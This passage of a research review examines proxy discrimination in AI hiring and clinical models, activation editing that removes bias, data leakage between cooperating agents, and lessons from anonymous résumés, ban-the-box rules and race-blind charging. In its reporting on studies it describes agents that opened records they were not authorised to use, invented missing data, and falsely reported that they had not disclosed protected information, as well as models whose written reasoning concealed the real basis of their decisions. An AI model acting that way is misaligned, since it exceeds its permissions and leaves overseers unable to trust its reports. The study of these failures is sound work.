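The researchers ran a simulation to see whether such clues could affect treatment. They assigned an imaginary condition to half of 4,028 real patients and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. They then trained a model to recommend the treatment from the notes, with no direct information about race. When the invented decisions favoured White patients by 30 percentage points, the model's recommendations favoured them by nearly 10. When the invented gap was 10 points, the model's was about 3.

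About a third of the bias therefore remained, through the same mechanism as in the earlier example, where a model rebuilt a penalty from first names. Both models learned from biased decisions, so the result does not show how a general-purpose language model would treat these patients.

A model can infer race even from data that contains no prose. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels. They compared 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients with similar ages, diagnoses and severity of illness, and their best model reached an AUC of 0.74.

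The most informative readings came from pulse oximeters, clip-on sensors that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, so skin colour can affect the results. Models predicted race with an AUC of 0.72 from heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximetry, but the AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced pulse oximetry with measurements from an arterial line. A hospital could hardly withhold oxygen levels from an agent that advises on intensive care, though more accurate sensors might remove some of the racial information. The study did not test whether race changed any treatment.

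In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stating the patient's race or sex outright. Changing the stated race or sex produced small but systematic differences in the models' recommendations. GPT-5.4, for example, recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, by 0.05 of a step on a five-step scale. The choice of model mattered far more, since the three agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance.

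If stating race has so little effect, inferring it might have even less. But an explicit label may make a model careful about discrimination when a proxy would not.

### Stopping a model from using what it infers

Information about an attribute can exist inside a model without affecting its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied Mistral-7B as it predicted how different demographic groups would answer survey questions. Parts of the model represented the groups in a way that closely matched real differences in opinion, yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. To show that a screening agent uses gender, a researcher would therefore have to change the agent's internal representation of gender and see whether the score changes, because finding the representation would not be enough.

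*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines hiring decisions made by language models. Instructions against discrimination worked well in simple tests but often failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

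The models also responded to a proxy for race. The researchers removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students.

The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this kind of bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

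Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations, the numbers they use to represent text, with a method related to concept erasure. For gender, the method has three steps:

1. Run the model on made-up examples about men and women, and find the direction, u, in which the average activations for the two groups differ.
2. Measure how far each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint, b.
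3. As the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

The formula for the last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v,u⟩ is the position of v along u. Suppose the average for women is 3 and the average for men is −1, so the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves to 1, and so does one at −0.5. The later steps of the model can then no longer tell the two apart along that direction.

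The method used one direction for race and one for gender, and it reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had found the race direction without using any information about colleges. This is the best evidence here that a model acted on race it had inferred, rather than on a college's prestige or location. It is not conclusive, because the same direction could carry other associations.

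Most of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the four models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 for the smallest. Unlike deleting the college from the summary, the method lets the screening agent read about the applicant's education.

An employer can use this edit only with access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally provide. The tests covered only Black and White applicants and men and women, so an employer concerned about disability or age would have to find and test new directions. Because the edit removes a difference only along the chosen direction, the employer would still need to change the clues in real applications and check that the scores stay the same.

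## Do message restrictions hold in working multi-agent systems, and what do they cost?

An employer that rents its models usually cannot edit their internal activations, so it depends on controlling what the agents tell each other. Tests of whole systems measure how often agents pass on facts that other agents do not need, and how many tasks fail when software prevents this. Most of these tests count disclosures and provide much less evidence about proxies.

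### What agents pass on by default

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, published in February 2026. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and company administration, and ran them on five models from 2024. In each run, a coordinator delegated work to one other agent. The researchers counted a leak whenever a sensitive field the task did not require appeared in a message, shared memory or the final output.

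Messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of the 4,979 completed runs, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, a message or the shared memory leaked data but the final output did not, so checking only outputs would have missed the leak. When a single agent did the same tasks, its final output leaked data in 43.2% of runs. Splitting the work among agents reduced leaks in final outputs, perhaps partly because the coordinator had a more structured prompt, but it also created new places where data could leak.

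| Model | Messages leaked | Final outputs leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% |

GPT-4o was much more careful than GPT-4o-mini about what it told users, but no more careful about what it told other agents. This means you can't judge how careful a model will be with other agents by how careful it is with users.

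Messages leaked about as often with no attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest kind of attack (66.3%). Agents tended to hand over the full context of a task when they delegated it. Of 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases.

Under this strict measure, one unnecessary field among dozens counts as a leak even if nobody outside the system sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe most of these cases as failures to minimise data rather than breaches of confidentiality. But a single unnecessary field can still matter, as gender does in the hiring example.

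### Telling agents to hold back

The easiest restriction to apply is an instruction to the agents. In a smaller set of scenarios without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues told the agents to protect privacy. Leaks in final outputs fell from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and shared memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output reduced output leaks to 1% but left leaks in messages and shared memory at 31%, because it didn't check either of them.

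The 31% starting rate is less than half the 68.8% in the main test. The absence of attackers can't explain similarly low rates in another small test, although the researchers say it does, because messages in the main test leaked just as often without attackers. The gap between the tests probably comes from the choice of scenarios or how the software ran them. Leak rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even within one paper.

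More specific instructions might work better. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks with no attacker. In one, an agent read an internal message about an important customer and then wrote to two outside partners, under a need-to-know rule that was different for each. The partner that registered the customer was not allowed to receive the customer's name or payment method. The delivery partner could receive the name but not the contract terms or payment status.

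Each model attempted every task ten times in each of two test systems, which the institutes had built separately. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the system and the set of tasks. The agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety requirements, so an unsafe run typically broke one or two rules out of several. They protected passwords and access keys well, but did worse when a user pressed them or when the sensitivity of a fact depended on the context, as with an applicant's gender.

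Agents that did the task well could still break safety rules. In one task, a customer with a delayed order pushed for the names and prices of the company's suppliers. In Singapore's system, two of the three models handled the order perfectly every time but also broke at least one safety rule each time, while the third model broke none.

Agents also gave false accounts of what they had disclosed. One noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, then included them in its reply to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. An employer that wants to know whether its intake agent obeys a rule must therefore read the agent's messages rather than rely on its report.

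Baek and colleagues tested single agents that dealt with people and tools, so their results are only indirect evidence about teams of agents. The results also depended heavily on the test system. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's.

### Intercepting the messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues also built an interceptor, a program that masks every sensitive field a task does not require before a message or a memory entry reaches another agent. They tested it on 120 scenarios with two software frameworks:

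| Measure | Without interceptor | With interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in messages and shared memory | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Leaks in final outputs | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 78.6% | 73.9% |

The interceptor removed most internal leaks but lowered task success by 4.7 percentage points, a loss of about 6% of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on 120 scenarios, and the researchers put the true drop between 1.2 and 8.2 points. Most of the failures came in scenarios where one agent had a legitimate reason to share data with another.

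Task success fell further, to between 35% and 65%, when El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a total ban on sharing sensitive data between agents in 50 other scenarios. Ogundoyin and Ikram say in one passage that the interceptor's redaction lowered task success by 4.7 points, and in another that the drop was 30 to 65 points. The larger figure probably comes from the test of the total ban.

The interceptor was given a list of each scenario's sensitive fields and of the few that the task required. An employer would not have such a list. The blanket redaction that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested had to find the protected facts without one, and it left 28.3% of the forbidden disclosures in place. That percentage and the interceptor's measure different things, but they suggest that finding the facts is harder than masking them.

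An employer would also have to cover outside tools and logs, which the interceptor did not check. In a sample of 100 scenarios for each model, agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and to logs even more often.

Task success is also a coarse measure of how much message restrictions impair the agents' work, because it only shows whether they reached the scenario's goal, such as booking the right appointment. If a restriction kept a screening agent from learning about an applicant's most relevant project, the agent could score the applicant too low, and a test of this kind might still count that as a success.

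### When an agent lacks a field it needs

A restriction can also change what the receiver does next. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in web forms for a user. The user gives the agent a summary with everything the form requires except one item. The agent can also access the user's full records, in a folder or a logged-in account, but the user has not authorised it to use them. The website asks for the missing item and suggests that further details would help, but gives the agent no hidden instructions.

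Cheong and colleagues tested this with three agent frameworks and models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents on all three frameworks opened sensitive records. The researchers scored each completed form from 0% to 100% according to how many kinds of unauthorised information it contained and how sensitive that information was. The scores averaged 36.2%. A separate score for information about other people, such as relatives and referees, averaged 38.6%.

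Some agents made up the missing item instead. In the job application scenario, the summary lacked the applicant's email address, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented one in every run. They disclosed nothing beyond the summary, but every application failed. When the summary included the address, Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time and still disclosed almost nothing. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents invent an email address because its format is predictable, but look in the records for an order number or insurance number because those are harder to guess.

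Leaving one item out of the summary reduced both usefulness and privacy. Across all scenarios and frameworks, agents completed 59.1% of tasks when the summary was complete and 41.1% when an item was missing. The share of tasks they completed without any unauthorised disclosure fell from 31.1% to 10.3%. Travel booking was an exception, because several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. With no missing item to deal with, they apparently focused more on the website's suggestions.

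Explicit instructions about which records to open and which fields to submit raised the share of tasks completed without disclosure to 23.3%, but lowered overall task success to 29.8%. Some models withheld so much that they entered "N/A" in required fields.

A check just before submission worked better. A separate model compared the completed form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content did not come from the summary. In a test with three models, this reduced the average disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2%, and task success stayed at 65%. The checker never altered required fields, so success was unlikely to fall. For the same reason, it did not remove the unauthorised details, such as an employer's name, that GPT-5.4 sometimes put into a required field about experience. A similar check on agents' messages would have to edit sentences, because a one-paragraph summary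 of an applicant has no optional fields to clear.

In the hiring system, suppose the intake agent leaves out employment dates because they reveal a career break, but the screening agent's instructions ask for years of recent experience. The screening agent might open the original application, where it would also see the gender field, or it might invent a figure. The employer can prevent the screening agent from opening the application by denying it access. To discourage invented figures, the employer could allow "not known" as an answer and specify how to score it. Cheong and colleagues did not test messages between agents, and their websites encouraged disclosure, so their percentages do not predict how often a screening agent would do either.

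### Changing the arrangement, the framework or the model

Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios and changed the system around them. They first varied the arrangement of the agents, keeping the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same framework, LangGraph. The table shows how often the protected fact reached an agent that was not part of the original pair, in runs without an attacker:

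| Arrangement | Fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% |
| Seven agents, one coordinating the rest | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all in direct contact | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all in direct contact | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all in direct contact | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The figure for the hierarchy rose to 52.2% with the strongest attacker. The researchers gave the added agents no permission to receive the fact, and the first row is zero by definition because a system of two has no added agents. The table therefore measures how far information spreads through a system. It does not show that larger groups are more likely to leak information, and the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement. Going from four agents to ten made almost no difference.

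The framework mattered far more. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the scenarios on eight frameworks, the leak rate was 43.4% with AutoGen and between 21% and 26% with LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. It was below 0.7% with Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. The highest rate was 150 times the lowest, although the model, the tools and the detector were the same. The gap between the two groups remained when the researchers repeated the test with more randomness in the model's output.

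The comparison did not measure whether the agents completed their tasks, so it is too early to choose a framework based on it. Agents that tell each other very little will leak very little, but they may also fail to pass on what the next agent needs. Baek and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake by excluding safety requirements that an agent never got far enough to break. These made up 19.1% of the requirements in one set of runs.

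Frameworks also differ in how information spreads. In the hierarchy, the protected fact reached an added agent in 24.7% of AutoGen runs, about half the rate for LangGraph, even though AutoGen leaked more overall. In AutoGen, a fact spreads further only if an agent repeats it in a new message. The fact reached an added agent 34.0% of the time when that agent was in direct contact with the source, but only 2.8% of the time when another agent had to relay it. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, and the corresponding rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. This supports the earlier case for separate messages over a shared context, though other differences between the frameworks may have contributed.

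Changing the model had a large effect too. In the arrangements with added agents, the fact reached one of those agents in 57% to 66% of runs with GPT-5-mini, 35% to 50% with Qwen3-32B, 21% to 24% with Llama 3.3 and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The hierarchy was clearly the worst arrangement only for Qwen.

Even for Gemini, which had a low average, the rate varied widely by type of information. In the hierarchy, it never passed on social security numbers, dates of birth or salaries, but it passed on addresses in 0.9% of cases, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. A model may recognise an identity number as private from its format, but a sentence about someone's past has no such distinctive format. An employer that tested its agents only with account numbers could therefore greatly underestimate how often they pass on other private information.

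Direct questions carried the highest risk of disclosure. The researchers scripted some turns in which one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, and 25.9% of those turns disclosed the protected fact, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. A need-to-know rule for the intake agent should therefore cover its answers to questions as well as its summary, in case the screening agent asks whether a career break was maternity leave.

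### Searching for facts that no message stated

All these results concern facts that an agent stated or paraphrased. Ogundoyin and Ikram confirmed no cases in which a reader could reconstruct a protected fact from messages that did not disclose it.

Most of the apparent reconstructions that were rejected came from a test that combined two agents' views. Of these 503 cases, 443 showed no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one of the agents already had the value word for word. In the test of single routes, the model had picked a decoy in 14 of the 22 flagged cases.

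This is reassuring only if the scenarios contained proxies to find, and they probably contained few. El Yagoubi and colleagues generated the records mainly with Faker, a program that produces realistic but random names, numbers and addresses. A random account number has no connection with a random address, so nobody could infer one from the other.

Ogundoyin and Ikram then made a second version of each scenario by replacing the protected value and leaving everything else as it was. Write S for the protected value and X for the rest of the record. Within such a pair X is identical for both values of S, so if the two versions are equally likely,

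I(X;S) = 0.

A message that satisfies noninterference can reveal no more about S than X does, and here X reveals nothing about S. A reader could learn which of the two versions the agent had received only through a causal leak. Some of the original records may still have contained a clue to the patient's diagnosis, such as a drug that suited it. After the swap, the same drug would have pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

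Real job applications are different, because a career break or a women's college remains associated with gender whatever the intake agent does. Studies have recovered gender, ethnicity or race from résumés and clinical notes that did not state it. Those documents contained such associations or wording that varied with a name, so the absence of reconstructions in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test does not contradict the studies' findings.

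Because the researchers checked for specific values, they would also have missed a statistical clue such as the German word "Fachkraft".

Ogundoyin and Ikram ran a second test that came closer to measuring causal leaks. They took 244 pairs of runs, each with an original and an altered version, in which neither version disclosed the protected value. They recorded 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tool calls, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. It was right 50.2% of the time after one turn, 56.6% after five and 50.0% after twenty.

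The result after five turns was too far above 50% to be due to chance, but it does not show that the protected value influenced the agents. The researchers always ran the original version first, so anything that changed between the two runs could have caused the difference. They concluded that the test was confounded and that a proper test would need to randomize the order or run each version repeatedly.

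The test could also have missed a real effect. The protected value was a salary in one scenario and a diagnosis in another, so the labels "original" and "altered" meant something different each time. If a higher salary made one agent more cautious and a different diagnosis made another ask more questions, the classifier would have had no common pattern to learn.

The earlier test for causal leaks, which changes only the applicant's gender, would avoid both problems if the tester ran the two versions in random order. The change from "female" to "male" means the same thing in every pair, so a classifier could learn any pattern the pairs had in common.

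## Does withholding information lead to fairer decisions?

Most studies of AI agents count leaks and completed tasks, and few measure whether withholding information made the final decisions fairer. Employers and prosecutors have tried similar rules with human decision-makers, and researchers have measured who got interviews, jobs or criminal charges. Some of the rules harmed the people they were meant to protect.

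### Anonymous résumés in France

In 2006 France passed a law requiring the removal of names and addresses from job applications, but never enforced it. In 2009 the government instead offered employers a voluntary scheme through the public employment service. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised experiment on the scheme's effects.

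The research centre J-PAL describes an experiment with the French employment service in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to pre-screen applicants, and 62% accepted. For each vacancy, an adviser picked out suitable applicants. The researchers then chose at random whether the firm received all of their résumés as usual or in anonymous form. The anonymous versions omitted the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The sample covered 598 vacancies and 1,268 applicants.

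The interview rate for minority applicants was 2.4 percentage points below the rate for other applicants when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points below when they were anonymous. The hiring gap also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity mainly changed who got them.

Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. First, with ordinary résumés, the firms that volunteered were more likely to interview and hire minority applicants than the firms that declined. Second, the volunteering firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories and other bad signs when the applicant came from a minority, which they could not do without knowing who the applicant was.

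Some invented figures illustrate the second reason. Suppose a firm deducts 10 points for an interrupted work history, but only 4 if the applicant comes from a district with few jobs. Half of minority applicants have such a history, and all of them come from these districts. A fifth of other applicants have one, and none of them come from these districts. Both groups then lose 2 points on average. If the firm can't see addresses and deducts 10 points from everyone with an interruption, minority applicants lose 5 points on average and the others still lose 2.

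The experiment cannot show what anonymity would do at firms that discriminate against minorities, since such firms had little reason to volunteer. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* likewise warns that a compulsory scheme might have had quite different effects. France abandoned the policy in 2015. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) cites research with the opposite result, in which anonymous résumés led to more interviews for women and minorities, although the benefit disappeared once the interview revealed who the applicant was.

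### "Ban the box" and statistical discrimination

In the United States, "ban the box" rules, named after the tick-box on application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records until late in hiring. Supporters hoped the rules would help people with records and narrow racial gaps in employment, because black men are more likely to have records.

The main worry was statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who lacks a fact about an individual falls back on the average for that person's group. Suppose an employer expects applicants without a record to score 70 and applicants with one to score 40, and calls back anyone it expects to score at least 65. In group A, 30% of applicants have a record, and in group B, 10% do. The groups are otherwise the same. (All these figures are invented.)

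If the employer can ask, it calls back everyone without a record, which is 70% of group A and 90% of group B. If it can't ask but can see which group an applicant belongs to, it works out an average for each:

group A: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61

group B: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67

The employer now calls back all of group B and none of group A. The gap in callbacks has grown from 20 percentage points to 100, although each group's average expected score is the same as before. People in group A who have no record lose out because they can no longer prove it. Real employers see other information too, so the effect would be less extreme.

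The employer can do this only if it can tell the groups apart. If it could see neither the record nor the group, it would have to treat everyone alike.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect. They assigned race and criminal record at random. Before the rules, employers that asked about records called white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical black applicants. After the rules took effect, that gap became more than four times larger, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research. The researchers controlled how the applications differed, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the change.

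Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, looked at employment rather than callbacks, using differences in when places adopted the rules. The Washington Examiner reported their finding that black and Hispanic men without college degrees became significantly less likely to have a job. A summary by Kreuze adds that highly educated black women and older, low-skilled black men became more likely to have one. Statistical discrimination predicts roughly these gains if employers assume that members of both groups are less likely to have a recent conviction.

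In a third study, Shoag and Veuger concluded that the rules helped low-skilled African American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a conviction and so gain more from being able to show a clean record. The effect on black men's employment is therefore in dispute. Studies of employment have to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that changed in the same places. Agan and Starr avoided that problem by randomising, so their experiment is the better evidence that employers rely on race when they lack a relevant fact, but it does not measure how many people lost jobs as a result.

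In a brief for the Cato Institute, *Does 'Ban the Box' Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen also cite research on the opposite policy. They write that letting employers see applicants' criminal records, drug test results and credit histories helped black applicants find jobs, because the strongest candidates could distinguish themselves. This happened even though the information is less favourable to black applicants on average.

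### Masking race in police reports

"Ban the box" hides a relevant fact and leaves race visible, while race-blind charging does the reverse. For a large US district attorney's office, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built software that removes race and its proxies from a police report before a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect. The receiver is a person rather than an AI agent, but the problem resembles that of the intake agent's summary because most of the information is in free text.

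The software looks for stated race, hair and eye colour, locations, and people's names, including those of police officers, since a prosecutor may remember where an officer works. It matches streets and neighbourhoods against a local list, and finds names using each report's list of participants and a program trained to recognise names. It replaces each item with a label such as "[Victim 1]", so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It removes "black" from "black male" but not from "black jacket". In 30 reports that a person also redacted by hand, the software found 97% of the items it should have removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

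Prosecutors reviewed each case twice. They first read the redacted report and recorded whether they would probably charge the suspect. A day or two later they saw the full report, along with any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why.

To find out how well the masking worked, the researchers had a colleague and several statistical models guess whether a case involved a Black suspect. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

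| Information available | Who guessed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged crime only | Model | 0.63 |
| Redacted report, one at a time | Person | 0.65 |
| Redacted reports, in pairs | Person | 0.70 |
| Redacted report | Model | 0.75 |
| Full report without the stated race | Model | 0.92 |

Deleting only the stated race would have achieved very little. With full masking, the person could guess race about as well as from the alleged crime alone, and a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. A simple model that averaged representations of the words' meanings still guessed better than the person, so the person's score makes masking look more effective than it would be if the receiver were a language model.

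The masking did not noticeably change charging decisions. Prosecutors charged 57% of the roughly 400 cases with a redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers estimated that a redacted review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 1.4. Before adjustment, prosecutors charged Hispanic suspects more often with a redacted review (68%) than without one (51%), but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers relied partly on surnames to determine who was Hispanic.

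This was a weak test of whether masking reduces bias. The researchers had planned to assign cases at random, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the redacted review. The office also had little bias to remove. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant racial difference in charging rates over six years of earlier decisions, after adjusting for the details of each case.

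After seeing the full file in the second review, prosecutors changed their first decision in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. In most of these, they dropped a case they had expected to charge. The changes are not evidence of bias, because the full file contained much more than race, but the final decisions were not blind.

### California's requirement

California has required race-blind charging since January 2025. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) sets out the procedure. Without knowing the redacted facts, a prosecutor first decides whether to charge the case. A second review of the full file then determines the individual charges. The office must record any change between the two decisions and the reason for it. Prosecutors may exclude several kinds of case from this process, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and gang crimes.

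Compliance has been uneven. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, asked all 58 counties in early 2025 whether they were complying. Five said they were not, and seven did not reply. Law360 reported that San Francisco had not started because it needed an estimated $1.4 million for software and staff. For 2025–26, Santa Clara County estimated its costs at $4.3 million and Sutter County at about $21,000. In August 2026 the commission ruled that counties and cities could reclaim such costs from the state.

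Half the counties use bc2, a program by Walia and colleagues that redacts reports with a language model. In 2025, 17 counties referred about 164,000 cases for blind review and completed 119,030. Los Angeles did not explain its incomplete reviews. In the other counties, prosecutors could not carry out a blind review of 7,972 cases. In 3,680 of these, the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, while missed redactions were a factor in 1,138. Prosecutors therefore learned the information by another route more often than through a missed redaction. The same could happen with a screening agent that is able to open the original application.

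Prosecutors probably also overlooked some missed redactions. Offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of processed reports. Walia and colleagues had a stronger model check 1,067 long police reports from across the country, and it flagged missed redactions in 6.7% of them with the latest version of bc2 and 30% with an earlier version. The earlier version often left in abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The checking model was strict and some of the misses it flagged were borderline, so its rates are not directly comparable with the offices' 0.7%.

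Perfect compliance would still leave many clues. The law covers stated race, skin colour and names, but not locations. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate 1,445 reports for many kinds of racial clue, and then predicted from the ratings whether the arrested person was White. They compared people only within the same county, because a prosecutor always knows the county:

| Clues available | AUC within a county |
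|---|---|
| All clues | 0.821 |
| Those left by the law's redactions | 0.702 |
| Those left after bc2 also removes locations and more physical details | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

The law's redactions removed about 41% of the signal above the minimum in the last row. The extra redactions in bc2 removed 43% of what was left. The researchers deleted whole categories of clue from the ratings instead of rating redacted reports, so these figures don't account for clues the software might miss.

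None of this shows whether charging has become fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a randomised trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, to find out. They also planned to measure unintended effects, such as higher charging rates for everyone. According to Arnold Ventures, which supports the work, they planned to include up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended and that its results might complicate their own findings.

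### Which lessons apply to AI agents

Unlike the decision-makers that such rules usually target, the French firms had been lenient towards minority applicants, and the American prosecutors had shown little sign of bias. An employer should therefore find out how its screening agent treats an attribute before hiding that attribute. Some hiring audits have found models that favour women or applicants with Black-sounding names. Hiding names from such a model would remove an advantage, as it did in France, and the employer would have to decide whether that advantage was a bias or a reasonable correction.

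The effect of withholding information is easier to test on a model than on a person. An employer can give the same application to two fresh copies of an agent and hide one attribute of the applicant from one of them, whereas a prosecutor who has read a report cannot forget it. Nghiem and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, as did Christian and Mazor, and both studies found that withholding an attribute can change a model's decisions. Neither shows that the decisions made without the attribute were better, since nobody knew which applicants would have done the job well.

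What to hide matters as much as whether to hide anything. Hiding gender resembles race-blind charging, but hiding a career break because it hints at gender is closer to "ban the box", since the break may also be relevant to the job. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 12% of women and 4% of men have had a break, and that the screening agent deducts 10 points for one. If the agent can't see breaks but can still infer gender from other clues, it might instead deduct the average penalty for each gender, which is 1.2 points for women and 0.4 for men. The average gap between women and men would stay the same, but the 88% of women who had never taken a break would now lose points too. An employer that hides such a fact therefore needs to hide gender thoroughly as well, or tell the agent how to score an applicant whose dates are missing.

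California's two-review process could also be used with agents. One copy of the screening agent would score the redacted summary, and another would later see the full application and explain any change to the score. The explanations would be weak evidence of why the score changed, because models whose hiring decisions varied with an applicant's race or gender have mentioned neither in their written reasoning. The employer would learn more by checking whether the second review lowers women's scores more often than men's.

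Walia and colleagues also suggest that people who cannot see a person's race may assume everyone belongs to the group they most expect, so prosecutors might treat all suspects equally but too harshly. A screening agent might similarly assume that every project engineer is a man. If it also considered career breaks a worse sign in men, it would apply the harsher standard to everyone, and more women than men would lose points.
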